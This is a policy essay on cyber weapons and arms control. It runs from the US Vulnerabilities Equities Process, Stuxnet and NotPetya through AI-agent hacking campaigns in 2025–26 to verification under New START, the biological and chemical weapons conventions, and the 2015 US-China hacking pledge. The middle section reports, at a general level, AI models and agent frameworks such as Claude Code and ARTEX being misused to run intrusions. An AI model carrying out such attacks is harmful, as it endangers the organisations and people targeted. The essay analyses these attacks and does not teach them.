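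American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw so it can be repaired or keep it for their own use. The White House published the process's charter on 15 November 2017, amid concern about the hoarding of flaws and the loss of classified hacking tools, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) gives priority to disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

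An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat with a recommendation to report it or keep it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies with a stake, which have five working days to agree or object. If they can't agree, a board of officials from across the government decides, by vote if necessary, and an agency that disagrees can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether the government could get the same intelligence another way. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

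One weakness is that the NSA runs the secretariat (Inside Privacy, *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, 2017), even though it is one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret. Outsiders also can't easily judge the results. The intelligence director's office reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but it did not publish how many they withheld.

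The risk of keeping a software flaw secret grows with time. In a 2017 RAND study of a private stockpile, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart found that somebody else discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance that a flaw becomes public within n years is 1 − (1 − 0.057)ⁿ, or about 25 per cent over five years. If AI tripled the yearly rate, the five-year chance would be about 61 per cent. These figures leave out theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue, and discoveries that a rival keeps secret.

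A large rise in the discovery of software flaws is plausible. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 flaws that it fixed in a single update, according to The CyberWire. Mozilla said people could have found all of them with more time. Faster discovery makes a flaw that a government keeps secret less valuable and strengthens the case for reporting it. But it may also tempt the government to use the flaw before someone else finds it.

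Unlike most forms of disarmament, reporting a flaw weakens any rival's weapon that depends on it, as well as the reporting state's own. Scrapping a missile, for example, leaves a rival's missiles intact. A state that reports a flaw needs no promise from its rival and no inspectors, but it gives up whatever intelligence the flaw would have provided.

### Stuxnet and the choice to limit damage

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in June 2010, spread well beyond its target. It sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Journalists and former officials attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has formally acknowledged it. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Yet almost none outside Natanz suffered physical damage, because the program acted only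 when it detected the particular industrial equipment it was designed to attack. Its makers also programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

Limits like these can protect bystanders from a cyber weapon, but they do not keep its methods secret. Stuxnet used several zero-day flaws, and once researchers had found the program, others could study it. The security company Kaspersky was still detecting attacks through one of those flaws years later.

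The contrast between Stuxnet and NotPetya weakens the claim that competition makes cyber weapons indiscriminate. The United States and Israel also had reason to hurry, because they wanted to slow Iran's progress towards a possible nuclear bomb. NotPetya's makers were attacking Ukraine, with which Russia was already in armed conflict, but they could have written narrower conditions or an expiry date into the program. They did neither, and the program even hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. This looks more like one government's tolerance for damage than a result of competition. The damage to foreign companies may even have been deliberate, as a warning against doing business in Ukraine.

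Two cases are too few to settle the question. Stuxnet's precision served its makers' own interests, since the sabotage worked as long as Iranian engineers thought their centrifuges were faulty, and damage elsewhere would have drawn attention. WannaCry shows signs of haste. It appeared four weeks after the leak, and its makers had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. But North Korea apparently wanted money, and there is no sign that it was trying to beat a rival.

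Competition between states mattered more in the NSA's earlier decision to keep the flaw secret. The agency wanted access to other countries' networks, but its secrecy also left American hospitals and companies exposed. States could agree to build limits like Stuxnet's into their cyber weapons, but others could check compliance only after an attack, because inspecting a cyber weapon beforehand may make it useless.

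### AI-enabled attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. From mid-September, hackers had used the company's Claude Code model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made a few important decisions. Only a few break-ins succeeded, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025). The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* called the operation modest in scope.

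Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. China's embassy in Washington called this "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it at the time. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the group.

In May 2026, Google reported that hackers had for the first time used AI to discover and exploit a zero-day. The flaw would have let them bypass the second login check on Google's products. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, considers the falling cost of zero-days the most important part of this development. They had been rare and expensive because finding them took skilled people. The think tank expects the change to especially benefit makers of commercial spyware, which in 2025 had already overtaken states such as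 China at the top of Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days.

Attackers also need less skill than before. In an earlier RAND experiment, AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage in hacking tasks, and they almost never completed the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had made hacking abilities much more widely available. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to compromise devices with weak passwords, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The GAO concludes that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. It also finds that AI helps defenders examine source code and network traffic, though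 there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's offensive or defensive ability.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September. The attackers were using ready-made programs that let AI agents run an intrusion. Developers had originally written these programs to test an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run.

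The NCSC was most concerned about ARTEX, a program whose code anyone could copy. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but, as with EternalBlue, nobody could recall the copies, which kept circulating along with a commercial version. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI warned on 13 November that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. One set of attacks, on South Korean financial institutions, exposed personal information on about 67,000 people.

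### State and criminal attacks

Governments and criminals use the same programs, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from competition between states. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had traced most of Britain's nationally significant incidents to hostile governments before the autumn, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The NCSC's November warning covered all kinds of attackers and included no estimate of the share working for states.

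Microsoft reported that a China-aligned group had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. American officials also suspected hackers linked to China of breaching an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and systems at the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the government had not publicly attributed those breaches, and China denied involvement. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* also quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who called for new international rules.

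Criminal gangs have grown too busy to collect all their ransoms. One told an American company that was ready to give in, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently", according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign that stole access to AI models and used it to fund more theft. This looks like ordinary crime, but Amazon linked it, with moderate confidence, to several groups with ties to China.

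The clearest sign of haste in 2026 comes from defenders. A series of outages hit Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control. TechRadar attributes them to companies and agencies rushing out software updates to stay ahead of attackers. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, writes more cautiously that widespread patching appears to have partly caused them. If so, pressure to move quickly did lead to unsafe deployment, though the pressure came from criminals as well as states, and the software being deployed was a security fix.

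### The shortage of experts

States have rarely gained much from cyberattacks so far, but Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI will change this. He gives three reasons why cyber operations have almost always been tactical, meaning that they served a limited, local purpose without broad and lasting effects. Attackers could not confidently predict what their operations would do, secrecy rules made the operations hard to organise, and there were too few experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer considers the shortage of experts the most important limit so far, and he expects AI agents to ease it more than the others.

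The shortage appears to be easing. The security research firm Irregular found that leading AI models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking tests until mid-2025 but reached 60 per cent by late autumn (Just Security, 2026). Laboratory tests are simpler than an operation against a defended network, but such a large gain in a few months is still meaningful evidence.

The main reply is that ordinary security practice still stops most attacks. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited in autumn 2026, and said best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easier to detect. Similarly, MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as saying that the new programs increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing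 attackers' methods.

This evidence doesn't refute Sulmeyer, because the NCSC was describing typical attacks in late 2026, while he is concerned with what a capable state could do with many more skilled operators. Organisations also may not use the defences they know about. Microsoft had released the patch almost two months before WannaCry struck. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's 2026 annual review began through four familiar routes.

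Neglecting security is also becoming more dangerous. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that obscure organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. AI agents can examine every organisation closely. Roth also observes that an alert may arrive in seconds while deciding to shut down a system takes an hour (Help Net Security, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026).

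Defenders could also use AI agents to respond, but they have to keep their own systems running, whereas an attacker loses little by breaking something. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects automated defence to struggle to keep up for this reason unless organisations approach it differently, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Google expects attacks to become stealthier, and in November 2026 it forecast sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports.

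The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* challenges Sulmeyer more directly. It argues that faster operations are more likely to be exposed or go wrong, and that these losses probably outweigh the gain in efficiency. More operators would not necessarily help a state predict what happens after it disables a bank or a power station. NotPetya reached an enormous scale without large numbers of experts, and it did not force Ukraine to give in. If states are shorter of control than of experts, AI could make large accidents more common before it makes cyberattacks decisive.

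### Offence for defence and deterrence

Supporters of offensive cyber operations argue that a state needs them to protect itself. An agency that can enter an attacker's network may learn of an operation in advance or disrupt the computers behind it. Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said in September 2026 that the Trump administration wants to frighten potential attackers as well as stop them. He cited an executive order that enables private security companies to fight back against hackers (Combs, 2026, *FBI working with private sector and US allies*).

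The case for deterrence is weaker than the case for intelligence. American cyber power did not prevent WannaCry or NotPetya, and Iran-backed attacks on the United States rose sharply after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Iran is a poor test, though, because a country already under attack has less to fear from retaliation in cyberspace. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, since nobody records the attacks that a government decides not to make.

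*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "Difficult to Deter" among the features of cyber conflict, along with the ease of working through proxies. A threat of retaliation depends on attribution, which means identifying who carried out an operation with enough confidence to act, and widely shared tools make that harder. Even a confident attribution may not lead to punishment when both sides do the same thing. Asked about Chinese espionage after the suspected breaches of American agencies, Trump answered, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

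Offensive skill also helps defenders, because the same work finds flaws to exploit and flaws to fix. The NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos, the model that helped Mozilla repair Firefox. But this supports searching for flaws more than it supports keeping them secret. An agency that reports the flaws it finds still improves its country's defences, and a thief gains much less from stealing its files. The Atlantic Council recommends that the United States, whose national cyber strategy emphasises offence, also pay for trials of defensive AI and move to programming languages that prevent whole classes of flaws.

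## What earlier arms treaties show about checking compliance

For decades, Washington and Moscow counted each other's nuclear missiles. The states that banned biological weapons in 1972 agreed on no inspections, while those that banned chemical weapons twenty years later let inspectors into military depots and private factories. States violated all of these agreements, but the other members could prove it sooner under some than under others.

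No inspection system catches everything. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the US government has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. A country with hundreds of missiles would hardly be threatened if a rival hid a few, but it might be seriously threatened by a few hidden flasks of a contagious germ.

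### Counting missiles and warheads

The first US-Soviet limits covered what satellites could see. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and American satellites could photograph Soviet silos without Moscow's help. But a photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries.

START I, signed in 1991, used a counting rule for warheads. Each missile counted as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in tests, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. If a type had been tested with ten warheads, 100 such missiles counted as 1,000 warheads even if each carried only six. The rule could overstate the total, but it gave an upper limit without a count of the actual warheads.

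New START, which took effect in February 2011, replaced this estimate with a real count. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not deployed. The limit of 800 guarded against breakout, since a country with many spare launchers could load them quickly. Bombers were an exception, each counting as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20. Both countries usually kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count.

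Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other how many warheads each missile carried and marked every missile and bomber with a unique identifier. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At those bases, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover as long as the number remained clear. In 2011 each side used all 18 of its inspections, and by the following year they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

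Inspectors who check only one missile per visit become more likely to detect cheating as visits accumulate. If a country secretly overloaded one missile in ten, and inspectors chose missiles at random on ten visits a year, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and an 88 per cent chance within two years.

The United States and Russia met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline, though this doesn't prove that the treaty caused the cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) reports critics' view that Russia would probably have reduced its forces anyway. American officials also complained that the limits left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of its new long-range ones. General John Hyten, then head of American nuclear forces, also worried about the new weapons but valued the treaty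 for what it let the United States see of Russia's forces.

### The end of New START

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026), and Russia did not let them resume. In February 2023, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. The U.S. State Department (2025) called the suspension legally invalid and reported that Russia had also stopped sending notifications, data updates and missile-test data. Russia said it would still keep to the central limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to count the warheads.

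In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new era of arms control that included China, but that no negotiations had begun with Russia or China.

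Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. In a small sign of movement, Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

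New START's checks worked in one sense, because Russia could not hide a refusal to admit inspectors, but they could not make it stay in the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States reacts too slowly to cheating, playing down violations to protect the negotiating process and complying long after its opponents have stopped. That is about half right for New START. The United States kept to the treaty's limits, but the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2023 the United States withheld some of its own data in response.

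### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile use. States may still work with dangerous pathogens for peaceful or protective reasons, such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors and requires no declarations. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

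The Soviet Union was one of those five, and it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

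From 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that visits would miss a determined cheat, who could move or clean up a small laboratory, while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and of the country's biological defences. A few weeks later The New York Times revealed some of that defensive work. A Pentagon agency had used commercial equipment to build a small plant that could make germs, to see whether a terrorist could do the same. Washington maintained that the work was legal because its purpose was defensive, but an inspector would have had trouble confirming or refuting that purpose.

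### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Each member declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian factories that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors check these declarations, watch the destruction of weapons and visit factories. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed governments to limit the inspections to protect trade secrets. A member may also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

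Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of them while inspectors watched. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012.

Inspectors use the lists of chemicals to decide where to look, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the lists, and waterworks use it every day, but a barrel of it dropped from a helicopter on a town is a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were also illegal as weapons long before members added them to the lists in 2020. Because the definition depends on purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does, it covers new chemicals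 as they are developed. Its weakness is that inspectors can't observe intentions and have to infer them from amounts, equipment and records.

The Biological Weapons Convention has almost the same criterion, so the definition can't explain why one ban has inspectors and the other has none.

Inspectors have done well at confirming what states declare but less well at finding what they leave out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force went on using sarin and chlorine. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the first sarin attack that investigators attributed to it. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stockpile. Less than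 six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

### How much inspection a state can accept

Arms control could save rivals a great deal of money, yet it is uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections have to meet two conflicting requirements. They must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much about the inspected state's other forces that the inspecting state would do better to attack or outbuild it.

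Suppose two states dispute something that yields one point a year, and each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so the whole is worth 10 points. State B could build a new weapon, and state A wants to inspect. In a war or an arms race, A expects 5 points and B expects 4, and the remaining point is lost. A secret attempt to build the weapon would take 0.18 points from B and have a 20 per cent chance of success each year. With the weapon, B would expect 8 points from a conflict.

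Let p be the chance that A catches an attempt within the year. Let W be what A would expect from a conflict after using whatever its inspectors had learned, which leaves B with 9 − W. To keep B honest, A can offer it the point that peace saves. B loses this reward if A catches the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because a finished weapon becomes known. Honesty therefore pays if

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8p) × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × [8 − (9 − W)] − 0.18.

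The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B expects to gain from the weapon, minus the cost. The inequality simplifies to p ≥ (W − 3)/4.

A must also prefer the deal to attacking. After the states share this year's point, A could attack next year, which is worth 0.9W today. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4) − 0.18 = 4.14. The deal has to match both alternatives out of a total of 10 points, including this year's, so 1 + 0.9W + 4.14 ≤ 10, and W can't exceed 5.4.

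Now suppose that A catches cheating 30 per cent of the time using only its own intelligence, that W is then 5, and that inspections raise both numbers. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 0.1 to W if the inspections reveal little else, and 0.2 if they reveal a lot more.

| Chance of catching cheating | Inspections reveal little else | Inspections reveal a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | W = 5.2: B cheats | W = 5.4: B cheats |
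| 60% | W = 5.3: the deal holds | W = 5.6: B cheats, and A would attack |
| 80% | W = 5.5: A would attack | W = 6.0: A would attack |

When inspections reveal little else, any detection rate from about 57 to 70 per cent supports a deal. When they reveal a lot, no rate works, because B complies only if the rate is at least 70 per cent and A holds back only if it is at most 50 per cent. The numbers are made up, but the two conditions are Coe and Vaynman's.

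In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, even for weapons that a state can build so quickly that others have little time to respond. With perfect detection, a state would learn of a violation at once and be no worse placed to respond than if it had never signed. On this view, the risk that a state could arm quickly is a reason for closer inspection, and it rules out a deal only if closer inspection is itself dangerous.

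Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how dangerous it can be when the inspections needed to check compliance also threaten a government's security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it was also in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam could reasonably see inspections as a threat, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Officials in Washington took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between inspection and security, though that is a strong claim to make about a single cause.

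The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) found ways to check compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own secret sites. The final version allowed intrusive inspections but limited where inspectors could go. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar device that distinguished between two Soviet missiles, one banned and one permitted, that looked identical from outside. It measured the neutrons their warheads gave off.

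Politics may have mattered as much as the sensors. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, as the second round of talks began, and Vaynman has argued in a book that changes of leadership can make agreements between enemies possible (summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026)). The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain. Such alarms seem more likely with germs or software than with missiles.

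### Missiles, germs and software compared

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by how widely the technology is used. These two scales help explain why the conflict is worse for some technologies. Inspectors must look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart. How hard that is depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Inspectors also learn more about things other than compliance when the technology is widely used.

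| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Where it is used | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Easy | Few military and civilian tasks | Repeated limits, later with inspections |
| Toxic chemicals | Hard | Few military tasks, much of industry | A ban with inspections |
| Pathogens | Hard | Few military tasks, much of medicine and industry | A ban without inspections |
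| Cyber tools | Hard | Throughout both | None |
| AI models | Probably hard | Increasingly throughout both | None |

A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. By the early 1970s space rockets were larger and stood on well-known launch pads, while missiles sat in silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the later limits possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The two changes happened within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

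Chemicals and pathogens are in much the same place in the table, yet only the chemical ban has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical weapons technology as niche and modern biotechnology as deeply embedded, although they describe both kinds of weapon as confined to specialised units and surrounded by large civilian industries. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it is so hard to verify, even though states did sign it. Because their theory can fit both outcomes, it is less informative than it looks.

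Vaynman and Volpe forecast that controls on AI will face insurmountable problems, partly because signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code. The Pentagon's use of Claude, a commercial model, fits this forecast. But they left components such as microprocessors out of their survey, so their results don't show whether states could limit AI through its chips.

People could also have called the obstacles to checking a nuclear test ban "insurmountable" in 1946, when American officials thought that only a powerful international authority could police atomic energy. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) recounts that in 1963 states banned tests in the air, in the sea and in space, where radiation sensors could detect them, but not underground. Better seismographs and exchanges of geological data then made it possible to negotiate a complete ban in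 1996. This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI, because a nuclear explosion produces seismic waves that anyone can measure, while Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable physical signal that would reveal a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

### Did the biological ban fail?

Critics of restraint see the ban on biological weapons as the clearest warning. The Soviet Union signed it, secretly built an enormous weapons programme and faced almost no penalty, while the countries that kept their word went without such weapons. These critics argue that a treaty nobody can check is worse than none because it gives the countries that comply a false sense of security.

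Defenders of the convention reply that the Soviet Union was exceptional. Nearly 190 states have joined, most have apparently never tried to make germ weapons, and no government today openly claims to have them. Even the Soviet Union hid its programme rather than withdraw from the convention, as it could have. The United States gave up its own weapons independently of the treaty. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed, because he and his advisers thought they had little military use.

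That last point also weakens the defenders' case. If germs are poor weapons, slow to act and liable to infect the side that releases them, many states would have done without them anyway, and the norm explains less of their restraint. No inspector has confirmed the claim that most states comply. The State Department believes that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, which Russia denies.

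It is harder to say whether inspections would have exposed the Soviet programme, but one set of visits offers some evidence. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites under a special arrangement. Their hosts denied everything, but the experts found a chamber for testing explosives and signs of undeclared smallpox research, and left convinced that the work was offensive. However, Pasechnik had already told them where to look, an advantage that routine inspectors would not have had.

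## The 2015 US-China pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal business secrets for their countries' firms. The pledge did not provide for inspections, and the evidence about compliance came from hacked companies and the security firms they hired. That evidence shows that Chinese hacking fell steeply, but mostly before the pledge.

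### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. These were the first such charges against employees of a foreign state, and none of the five has stood trial. The victims were five companies and a trade union, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar firm SolarWorld, including letters from its lawyers about a trade dispute.

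The United States accepts that governments spy on each other for security and collect general economic intelligence, but it objects when a government steals secrets for particular companies. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) points out that few other countries would recognise this distinction. Beijing called the American complaints hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the scale of American surveillance in 2013.

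In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American property of foreign hackers and anyone complicit in their thefts. By late August, weeks before Xi's first state visit, the press was reporting that the White House might use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, head of the party's domestic security commission, to Washington. After an all-night meeting, the administration put the sanctions on hold but kept them as an option (Hackett, 2015, *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*).

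### What the pledge covered

Under the pledge, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The wording is the same in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so the two sides at least agreed on what they had promised. They also set up a hotline and twice-yearly talks on cybercrime, and welcomed a 2015 United Nations report on norms for cyberspace.

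This was a political pledge, like later US-Chinese understandings on AI. It set no penalty and no procedure for deciding whether someone had broken it. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The American Presidency Project, 2015), Obama said the question was "are words followed by actions?" and that his government would be watching.

The pledge did not cover spying for state purposes. Hackers had recently taken records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, and American officials traced the theft to China. That would not have broken the pledge, because a government wants such records for intelligence. Segal recalls in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, even expressed some professional admiration for the theft.

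Two terms narrowed the promise further. "Knowingly" excuses a government whose hackers steal on their own, and Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. "Intent" is hard to prove when a stolen file, such as navigation software, could help either a missile designer or a commercial manufacturer. Segal and Laskai note in *A New Old Threat* that thefts from defence contractors and makers of dual-use technology might fall outside the pledge.

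Under the pledge, both countries could go on building cyber weapons and training people to use them. The United States gave up little, since Obama maintained that it did not steal for commercial gain. China conceded more, at least on paper. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, saw the pledge as the first sign that Beijing accepted the American distinction between commercial and security spying. China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed the norm against commercial hacking in November.

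### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on what followed is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant, reviewed activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. It used data from its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and its detection products, and counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them on American networks.

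FireEye dates the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. According to MIT Technology Review, FireEye's monthly chart peaks at just over 70 active compromises in September 2013 and falls to about 10 by the beginning of September 2015. The number had thus fallen by about 85 per cent before the presidents met. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, reads the same chart as showing fewer than 10 by May 2016.

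The monthly chart presumably counts a break-in again for every month it stays active, since four months at 70 would already exceed the total of 262. If so, the line could fall because hackers broke into fewer networks or because companies removed them sooner. Companies may well have started removing them faster after 2013, when Mandiant and others published details of the hackers' tools.

FireEye's evidence was also incomplete. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, argues that the company's customers were representative because they included more than half of the Fortune 500. But Porter, who was FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, concedes that hackers might have shifted to targeting firms without outside security help, or the foreign subsidiaries and partners of American companies. Investigators sometimes cannot tell what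 an intruder took. Because FireEye looked only at groups linked to China, its figures do not show whether the United States kept its side of the agreement.

This finding was bad for FireEye's business, and a security company might be expected to exaggerate threats rather than report a decline. When FireEye announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about 10 per cent of its staff, executives blamed the downturn in Chinese hacking. The heads of the NSA and the CIA, who had their own sources, also reported a decline that year.

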